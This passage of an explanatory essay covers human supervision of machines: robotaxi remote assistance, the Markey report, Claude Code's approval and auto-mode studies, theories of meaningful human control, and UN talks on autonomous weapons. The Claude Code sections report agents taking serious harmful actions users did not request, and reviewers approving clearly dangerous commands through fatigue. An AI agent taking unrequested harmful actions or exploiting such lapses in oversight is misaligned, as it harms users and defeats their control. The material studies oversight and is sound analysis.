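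The supervisor starts **planning** by choosing the route on a chart. They expect the vehicle to use 6 per cent of its battery per kilometre, or 60 per cent for the whole trip, leaving 40 per cent in reserve. The supervisor might also rehearse the route in simulation, following Sheridan's suggestion that operators be allowed to try out their commands on a computer model first.

**Instructing** means putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out. Sheridan describes rules of the form "if this, then that, else something else". For example, if the camera loses the pipe for ten seconds, the vehicle returns to where the camera last detected it; otherwise, the vehicle stays three metres above the pipe. The supervisor writes no rule about unusual battery use because the possibility does not occur to them.

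**Monitoring** means comparing the mission's progress with the plan. The submersible reports its position and battery level once a minute. After two kilometres it has used 20 per cent of the battery instead of the planned 12. No alarm sounds because the vehicle is following its instructions exactly, so only someone who remembers the plan will notice the extra battery use.

The supervisor can think of two causes. One is that the vehicle is travelling against a current, which will help it on the way back. The return may then use only 4 per cent of the battery per kilometre, and the whole trip 70 per cent, which is acceptable. The other is that a fishing line has caught in the propeller. In that case the vehicle will use 10 per cent per kilometre in both directions and run out of power just as it reaches the ship. To find out, the supervisor orders the vehicle to go back 500 metres. This uses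 5 per cent of the battery. With a current it would have used 2 per cent, so the propeller is probably at fault.

The supervisor then **intervenes** simply by cancelling the inspection, which changes the goal without touching the steering. The submersible travels the remaining 1.5 kilometres to the ship and arrives with 60 per cent of its battery charge left. The supervisor could also steer by hand, but this works poorly over a slow underwater link.

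**Learning** happens afterwards. The supervisor adds a rule that the vehicle must turn back if it uses more than 8 per cent per kilometre over any 500 metres. Next time, the computer will detect the problem itself, so the instructions now cover a decision that used to depend on monitoring. But the new rule would also cancel a mission if the vehicle met a harmless current. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report warns that supervisory control relies on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them. An error in a rule may do no damage until the conditions it overlooks arise, which may be long after the rule was written.

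### Approval and veto

If the supervisor does not answer in time, a machine that needs approval does not act, while a machine subject to a veto goes ahead, as in the earlier lane-change example. If the supervisor does answer in time, the outcome is the same for both.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. The operator examines nine out of ten in time and always judges those correctly. If the machine must wait for approval before each action, no dangerous action goes ahead, but the machine holds up 98 of the 980 harmless ones. If it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action, it holds up no harmless actions, but about two dangerous ones go ahead.

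Approval has that advantage only if the operator leaves unexamined requests unanswered. If the operator approves every request they have no time to read, the same two dangerous actions go ahead as under a veto, and the log will show a human approval for each.

A veto works only if the operator has time to understand the situation and respond. If a van allows four seconds for a veto and the link takes 0.3 seconds in each direction, the operator has 3.4 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to understand the screen, as in the earlier example of the van at 50 km/h, cannot use the veto.

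The two arrangements also differ when the link drops. A van that needs approval will wait, which is fine at the kerb but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft cannot wait in the same way. A van that acts unless vetoed receives no reply both when the operator agrees and when the message never arrived, so a basic design would carry on with the action even though nobody could stop it.

Designers can avoid this by having the control station send a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The van starts the countdown only after the station confirms that the proposal is on the screen, and it treats a missing heartbeat as a refusal. These checks prove that the screen works, but not that anyone is looking at it. Proving that would require the operator to press a key for each proposal, which would turn the veto into an approval.

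Approvals can also arrive too late. If an operator tells a van to cross a junction and the message takes six seconds, the gap in the traffic may have closed. The van therefore needs to reject old approvals, or check the road again before acting on them.

### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is a form of supervisory control in which the vehicle usually contacts the operator first. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, found no published account of how vehicles and remote operators pass tasks to each other, so they asked nine experts to lay out the process.

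The delivery van might detect a dark object in its lane and fail to identify it as a flattened box or a piece of metal. It then slows down, stops and sends the control centre a request with its camera images, and perhaps a map of the detected objects and its proposed path. The assistant needs a moment to understand the scene, especially if they were dealing with another vehicle a few seconds earlier.

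The assistant might answer by identifying the object, permitting a manoeuvre the van has proposed, or clicking points on the road for the van to follow. The van compares the answer with what its sensors detect and works out a path. It may change the suggested path or reject it. If it accepts, it drives past the object by itself and then continues without the assistant.

Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people try the clicking method in an online prototype. The participants guided a car for about 50 metres through an American neighbourhood by clicking on photographs of the road. Such a test can show whether a screen is easy to use, but not how well people judge moving traffic, because the photographs are still.

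*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance from driving by how the vehicle uses the person's answer. The vehicle is still driving if the answer goes into the software that perceives the road or plans the path, but the person is driving if it goes straight to the controllers for steering and brakes. The equipment on the person's desk does not determine which of the two is happening. For example, an assistant could turn a steering wheel to show that they would go round an object, and the vehicle could treat this only as information about the object.

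The vehicle's ability to refuse guidance is an important safeguard, but the van asked for help because it could not identify the object, so it cannot check the assistant's identification. It can still reject a path that runs into a wall it clearly detects. Shi and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when a vehicle is outside its operating domain, the conditions it was designed for. Its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there, and an assistant who says the way is clear may lead it to ignore something it has detected. They therefore require the assistant to keep watching in such cases, but consider watching optional when the vehicle stays within its operating domain.

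### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Until 2026, the public knew little about how companies used remote assistance. On 3 February that year, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions each. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published on 31 March, summarises their answers.

All seven use remote assistants, who generally give guidance, approve a proposed action or clarify what the vehicle's sensors are detecting, but do not steer, brake or accelerate. Only Tesla lets its operators take control and drive, at up to 10 mph. That limit reduces the force of a collision, but it did not prevent the five Tesla crashes described earlier, which all happened below that speed.

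The companies' delays varied a good deal. These are the one-way figures in the report, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | not given |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 | not given |
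| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Markey's office concludes that each company has set its own safety threshold, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in 300 milliseconds. This delay matters less for a stationary van than the several seconds an assistant may need to understand the scene. Tesla's silence about delay is more troubling because its operators also drive vehicles remotely.

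The report is especially critical of Waymo, the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. Half of its assistants work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance. Markey's office takes Waymo's own figures as a refutation, because the delay is 100 milliseconds longer for overseas assistants. But the figures don't show that this extra delay makes an assistant's advice worse. Knowledge of the traffic rules where the vehicle is driving seems a more serious concern, because an assistant may have to interpret a sign or signal for the vehicle.

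The companies defended their systems on two main grounds. They said their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance, and several explained that a vehicle that cannot reach an assistant in time is often designed to go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside. Markey's office replied that a vehicle that has to stop without help depends on that help. Both claims can be true, because a vehicle may be able to stop safely by itself but still need a person to finish its journey. The companies' defence then depends on whether the vehicle can reach a safe place from wherever it gets stuck, and the report contains no test results on this.

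The companies also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant had been looking at old images. Waymo said that its software can reject advice. But Markey's office cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. This shows that vehicles don't always reject bad advice, though one case can't show how often they follow it.

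None of the seven would disclose how often assistants intervene. Without this number, outsiders cannot tell whether a vehicle needs help every few miles or every few thousand. A high rate would not necessarily mean a worse vehicle, because a cautious vehicle may ask for help more often than a reckless one. The rate would be more informative alongside the reason for each request, the time until someone answered, and the share of answers the vehicle rejected.

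Senator Edward J. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his report argues for regulation. His office announced the same day that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill with rules on delay, qualifications, location and reporting. But most of the report's factual findings come from the companies' own replies, and the companies could correct the record by publishing more.

### Software agents that ask permission

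Software agents can also wait for approval or carry on until someone interrupts them. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users can let it work without asking, and can stop it at any point. Anthropic can therefore observe on a large scale how people move from one form of supervision to another.

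Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

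Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It reads the two increases together as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives more weight to how small the second increase is, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

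The average could rise even if no one became more attentive. Suppose that all users, new and experienced, interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when the agent runs freely. If 20 per cent of turns run freely, the overall rate is 5 per cent. If 40 per cent do, it is 9 per cent. These percentages are invented to fit the increase, but they show that the change in settings alone could produce all of it. That would support Anthropic's claim that people change their method of supervision, but not its suggestion that experienced users may have better instincts about when to intervene. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start.

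An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the user missed. If five turns in a hundred contain a harmful action, one person who interrupts nine turns might stop all five, while another who also interrupts nine might stop none. To judge how well each person supervised, Anthropic would have to know which actions were harmful and how many of those each person stopped.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had received enough help. Claude, the model behind the agent, assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data.

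The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. This safeguard also does not help when the agent is confident but wrong.

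It is hard to stay attentive throughout the longest turns. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's data does not indicate whether anyone was at the screen.

### How well people review an agent's requests

The usual objection to having a person approve every action is that people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless.

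The article's controlled experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

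Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which separate software checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The human tester had refused six of the commands that it let through, so adding the tester's review to the automatic check would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode,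 so the two groups may have been doing different work.

If the user walks away, an agent that needs approval waits at its next request, whereas in auto mode it continues and only the automatic check can stop it. The agent goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

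Many users had already stopped approving each action individually before the default changed. By June 2026, about a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Such a rule is a decision about every future command that fits it, including ones the user has not imagined, much like the battery rule for the submersible.

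People rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must have been matters of taste, and a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command. But users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is hard to do with a single command out of several hundred.

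## Deciding whether the control is meaningful

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. They could have refused it, so the decision was formally theirs, but few people would say they controlled what the agent did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, quote the defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre on the extreme case, in which the person's whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

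Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013 to rule out arrangements like this. Diplomats and scholars took it up before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, then developed a theory of what it requires, and most later work on the subject starts from that theory.

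People can take part in a process without controlling it. They may be able to influence one part but not a more important one, like a remote operator who can stop a van but can't correct the map that keeps sending it onto a closed road. They may also lack information or options, or have both and misjudge what the machine can do.

These failures affect who can be held responsible. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and the operator may not meet these requirements. A regulation that names the operator as responsible may therefore be unfair to the operator and hard to enforce in court. If nobody else meets the requirements either, no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm, a situation called a "responsibility gap".

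### Guidance control

The theory comes from the debate about free will. In 1998 the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked when people are responsible for ordinary actions, given that those actions have causes like everything else. They answered that responsibility requires guidance control, which has two parts.

The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against acting. This means that, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person using that process would recognise strong reasons to act differently and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise strong reasons to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to leave the house, so their decision process doesn't respond to those reasons.

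The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing.

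Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both parts to a larger process made up of people, software, screens and machines. They draw on a disputed idea in the philosophy of mind, that human thinking can extend into the tools people use. A reader who rejects that idea can still ask whether the larger process responds to reasons and whether anyone has made it their own.

### Tracking

The first part becomes the **tracking** condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In that theory, a person knows something only if they would have believed differently had the facts been different. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but does not know the time, because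 they would have believed the same thing if they had looked an hour later.

Their clearest example for machines is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because it had learned to detect snow, and most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Correct answers therefore do not show that a system tracks the right thing. To check that, testers have to vary the animal and the snow independently.

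To pass this test, a delivery van should brake for a child in the road but not for a shadow. Its behaviour should also change when people's reasons change. For example, if the council closes a street for a festival, the van should stay out even though the road surface hasn't changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, short of perfection, and that systems based on machine learning could meet it. People can also help a system pass the test by changing its surroundings, for example by giving vehicles that handle cyclists badly a lane of their own.

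### Tracing

The second part becomes the **tracing** condition. Philosophers already use the word for cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

At least one person who designs, deploys or uses an autonomous system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for the system.

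An airline pilot with an automatic collision-avoidance system has to check before the flight whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check is responsible if the system later prevents that action. But pilots can't inspect everything, so they rely on engineers and mechanics. If one of them failed, that person may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

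The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but leave its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is still a responsibility gap in this case, because each group has only part of the necessary understanding.

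### Two vans

A system can satisfy either condition without the other, as two invented cases show.

All summer, one company's van gives cyclists room and obeys temporary closures, and it would do so in any traffic or weather likely that season, so it passes tracking. The supplier's engineers know that it cannot find the lane under snow, but they leave the company to decide when to run it. The company's manager accepts that she will answer for any accident, but she believes that the van can drive in all weathers, and the manual doesn't mention the problem with snow. She is the only person who would cancel a run in December, and she doesn't know that she has a reason to. Tracing therefore fails even before anything goes wrong, because no one both understands the van's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

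At another company, the manager has read test results showing that her vans recognise school crossing attendants by their yellow coats and often miss those who wear something else. She knows that people will rightly blame her if a van fails to stop, and she asks the schools on the route to have attendants wear yellow. One morning a substitute turns up in a dark coat, and the van does not stop. The case meets the tracing condition because responsibility leads to a manager who understood how the van behaved and knew she would be to blame if it failed. It fails the tracking condition because the van was responding to the colour of a coat, while her reason for wanting it to stop was the person holding the sign.

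### Whose reasons count

Suppose a third manager chose these vans because they save time by ignoring some crossing attendants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of this case, in which a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and the commander is clearly to blame. They consider meaningful control necessary for good conduct but not sufficient.

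This conclusion is harder to accept given their argument elsewhere that the autonomous weapons of 2018 fail the tracking condition because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. A weapon then fails if the lawmakers' reasons count but passes if only the commander's do, so somebody must decide whose reasons are relevant before the condition can be applied.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, but reply that the choice is moral and varies with the setting. A self-driving car should always respond to the traffic rules set by a public authority, and sometimes to unwritten customs of the road, but perhaps not to one driver's own interpretation of either. The reply is reasonable, but it means two assessors could examine the same van, agree on every fact and reach opposite conclusions. They can avoid this only by writing down, before they start testing,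 whose reasons count.

### Control or good behaviour

Another objection to tracking is that it describes a well-behaved machine and has little to do with control. In everyday language, controlling something means being able to make it do what one wants. A van that always drove considerately would seem to satisfy tracking even if nobody could influence it.

The test is whether the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. Suppose a van never exceeds 20 mph near a school. If it drives slowly only because its battery is old, it will still go at 20 mph after the council lowers the limit to 15, and its earlier compliance was luck. If it slows to 15 in response, the council has exercised a distant but recognisable form of control over the van, without touching it or knowing that it exists.

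The complaint still partly applies to systems that respond well to facts but badly to instructions. A van might brake for every child but ignore the council's new speed limit. It would be responding to the world but not to people, which is only half of what tracking requires, and an assessor who tested only how safely it drove would miss the failure.

### Four checks

Engineers need something more specific than two philosophical conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties that a system should have. The group, which includes van den Hoven, reached them through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers. The paper illustrates them with a self-driving car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

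The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". An ordinary operating domain covers what a system can do, and the moral one adds what it ought to do. An autonomous van may be able to cut through a hospital's ambulance bay at night, but the people responsible have to decide whether it should. If they decide it shouldn't, they have to keep it out by technical means such as a geofence, a boundary drawn on its map. The group concedes that the edges of such a domain will stay blurred because people disagree about morals. People should therefore make the decisions in borderline cases.

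A person's understanding of the software and the task should also be compatible with the software's model of the person and the task. It is dangerous if a driver believes that the car is driving while its software operates as if the driver were in charge. An assessor could pause a simulation, ask the van's operator what the van will do next and compare the answer with the van's plan. The assessor also has to check the software's model of the operator, which may include the assumption that the operator always answers within ten seconds.

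The group's third property, which follows Flemisch and colleagues, is that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. The remote operator whose stop command reaches the van too late fails this check, as does a manager who has the final say over hiring but just approves the software's recommendations.

Finally, what the system does should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. After the van drove past the crossing attendant, an investigator should be able to find out who approved the route, when, and based on which test results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this requirement is stricter than the original tracing condition. It is also easier to check, because it produces records.

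An assessor can use the four properties to decide what to examine, but they include no thresholds. The two scenarios are illustrations rather than trials, so they can't show that systems with these properties cause less harm.

### Who could have changed the outcome

The people who could have prevented a failure often work far from the machine. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) arranges the people and other factors involved in layers. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are closest to the operation. Designers, manufacturers and trainers come next, along with the surroundings in which the system works. Government, regulators and society are furthest away.

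In Calvert's process, an assessor first lists these parts. They then ask who can control the system directly and who can influence it from a distance, trace the chain of control back to people with the necessary knowledge, and examine how well the system responds to human intentions.

In the case of the crossing attendant, a remote assistant could not have intervened, because the van never sent a request for help. The supplier could have retrained the software to recognise the sign, and the council could have barred the vans from streets with schools at certain hours. Calvert distinguishes such deliberate changes from learning on the job, as when an operator gradually notices that the vans react to coats. This learning is slower and depends on the operator telling someone.

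Calvert concedes that the framework captures tracing better than tracking, which depends on the details of each design, and presents it as guidance. One risk is that the longer the list of people with some influence, the easier it is for each of them to assume that another will act. The tracing condition helps correct this because it requires at least one of them to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

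### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person overseeing a system needs four things to be effective. These are enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power and knowledge correspond closely to what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call ability. Self-control and fitting intentions are additional requirements. A night-shift operator who understands the van, has a working stop button and knows that others will blame her for an accident satisfies the tracing condition. But she lacks self-control if she can't stay awake, and she lacks fitting intentions if she has decided to ignore alarms to finish early.

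These conditions also help to diagnose a failure. Anthropic's testers could refuse the command and see its text on the screen, so they had causal power and at least some of the knowledge they needed. The fall in refusals over a long session suggests that their attention declined, and having little at stake may have weakened their intentions. These problems need different remedies, since shorter sessions might restore attention but would not make anyone care more about the result.

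An effective overseer isn't enough for meaningful control. A company could employ effective overseers for a system whose purpose no outsider would accept. A system can also be under meaningful control with no overseer while it runs, if it responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it has accepted responsibility for it.

### Blame for the nearest person

The most damaging objection in practice is that talk of human control supplies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little power over what happened.

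In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked had she been watching, so she had some control over the outcome. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to put one person in the car instead of two and to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

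Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues share this worry and warn against treating people as an ethical or legal "scapegoat". They address it with the rule that a person's responsibility must not exceed their authority, and their authority must not exceed their ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing is meant to do more than identify who is to blame after harm occurs, since it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

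Both replies work only if the assessment takes place before the accident and can lead to the conclusion that nobody has enough control. A company that writes "the operator remains responsible" into a manual has met neither condition, because it has assigned responsibility without checking what the operator understands or can do.

### Weapons as the hard case

A person activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is different if its operator decides on targets and the use of force.

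Scholars disagree about when a person has to decide to attack. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can have sufficient control without this if they follow a proper procedure for choosing targets and weapons, such as NATO's. In his view, following the procedure ensures that commanders use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and makes it clear that they are to blame if they don't follow it.

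Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because control does not have to be close in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require generals to assess all this without ensuring that they are able to do so.

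Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, prefers the term "meaningful human command". She models the idea on advance care directives, in which patients decide, while still able, which treatments they would accept later. A commander would likewise authorise certain actions in advance, with time to deliberate, for operations that run too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise. The term describes more accurately what commanders do. But commands are normally given to people, and a soldier can see that an order no longer serves its purpose, or refuse one that is unlawful. With a weapon, the outcome depends on how well the commander anticipated the situation in the directive, so Saxon's list applies in full.

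Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | The software lists targets, and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | The software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack |
| 4 | The software selects a target, and a person has limited time to veto |
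| 5 | The software selects and attacks without a person |

According to Calvert's summary, their rules are "if-then" statements. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks, and the "then" part sets the human control required. The stricter levels apply by default. States may agree on exceptions if, with less control, a person can still prevent unlawful attacks, someone remains accountable and moral agents still make the decisions about life. A ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea is an obvious candidate for level 4, since the crew has only seconds to react and the targets are objects rather than people.

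This sensibly avoids demanding the same control for a missile defence as for an attack on a town. But a level describes a procedure, and people can follow a procedure without controlling much. Anthropic's testers worked at the equivalent of level 3, and people were nominally in charge of the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The model also depends on states agreeing on the exceptions, which has proved very hard.

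### The wording in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

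The term "context-appropriate" did not settle the dispute between Asaro and Roorda. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether people must always exercise control while the weapon selects and attacks its target, or could in some situations exercise it indirectly and earlier.

The phrase's position in the draft also mattered. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair explains that he moved it from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. There, it looked more like an additional requirement.

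By August 2026 the draft had a paragraph on human judgement and control with four specific measures, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) valued as practical guidance. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The addition matters because a computer, like a thermostat, can exercise control without human judgement.

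The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Before the adoption, Turkey put its reservations on record, and an automatic United Nations transcript of its statement contains the phrase "control and human judgment". If that is the final word order, "human" modifies only "judgment". Turkey added that it does not read the phrase as a new legal standard, or as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

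The report also describes which weapons it covers. The chair stressed to the delegations that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description covers a system if personnel specify only a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack. If personnel have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, by contrast, they have determined a specific group of targets.

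Other parts of the text became weaker in the final days. The chair deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and "should" might have diluted existing obligations. He also changed a requirement to ensure understanding of the weapon into one that it "can be understood", as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Tracing has the same weakness, since it requires only that someone be in a position to understand.

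Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But it criticises Russia, the United States and others for insisting on cuts that left the final version without references to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are serious losses for anyone applying the tracing condition, because commanders can hardly understand a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and investigators need traceable decisions to find out who was responsible.

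### For and against binding rules

Few states openly oppose human control. Russia called it an important element of compliance with the law, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, sees no convincing case for new prohibitions, and expects autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. The United States also opposes a binding agreement. Turkey rejected a treaty now and said that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards one.

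Supporters of binding rules reply that existing law is too open to interpretation. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argues that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon's attack is a war crime. This argument is close to the philosophers' argument for tracing. By August 2026, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

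Britain and China were less definite at the preparatory meeting. Both welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate with broad or mutual agreement, but neither called for a treaty there.

The Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", its president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

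Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

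Because the forum decides by consensus, a few determined states can block a treaty there even against a large majority, and the new mandate does not change that. In the meantime, humanitarian law still applies to these weapons. Within that law, each state still decides for itself what human control of its weapons should involve, which is largely what Russia had asked for.

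## Choosing a form of control for each function

Designers can choose a form of control for each function of a machine. A rule that sets one form for the whole machine is too coarse for designers, because the same machine does some things in milliseconds and others over several minutes.

For example, a delivery drone might carry parcels from a depot to people's gardens while a remote operator supervises several drones at once. Its designers start by listing its functions, such as staying level in gusts, avoiding wires, following a route and picking a landing spot. For each function, they ask what harm a wrong action could do and how fast. A bad route wastes battery over several minutes. Landing in a bad spot could injure a child, although the drone can hover while someone checks the spot. A wrong motor command in a gust could bring the drone down within a second.

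If a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, the automation can act alone and someone can read the log later. If it could hurt somebody, the designers have to find out whether a person could step in. According to McDermid's University of York post, that person needs enough time, knowledge and skill to do so. If any of the three is missing, the designers have to change the function until all three are present or rely on control set in advance, through operating limits and automatic stops.

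### The time test

A person can intervene only if the time available is longer than the intervention takes:

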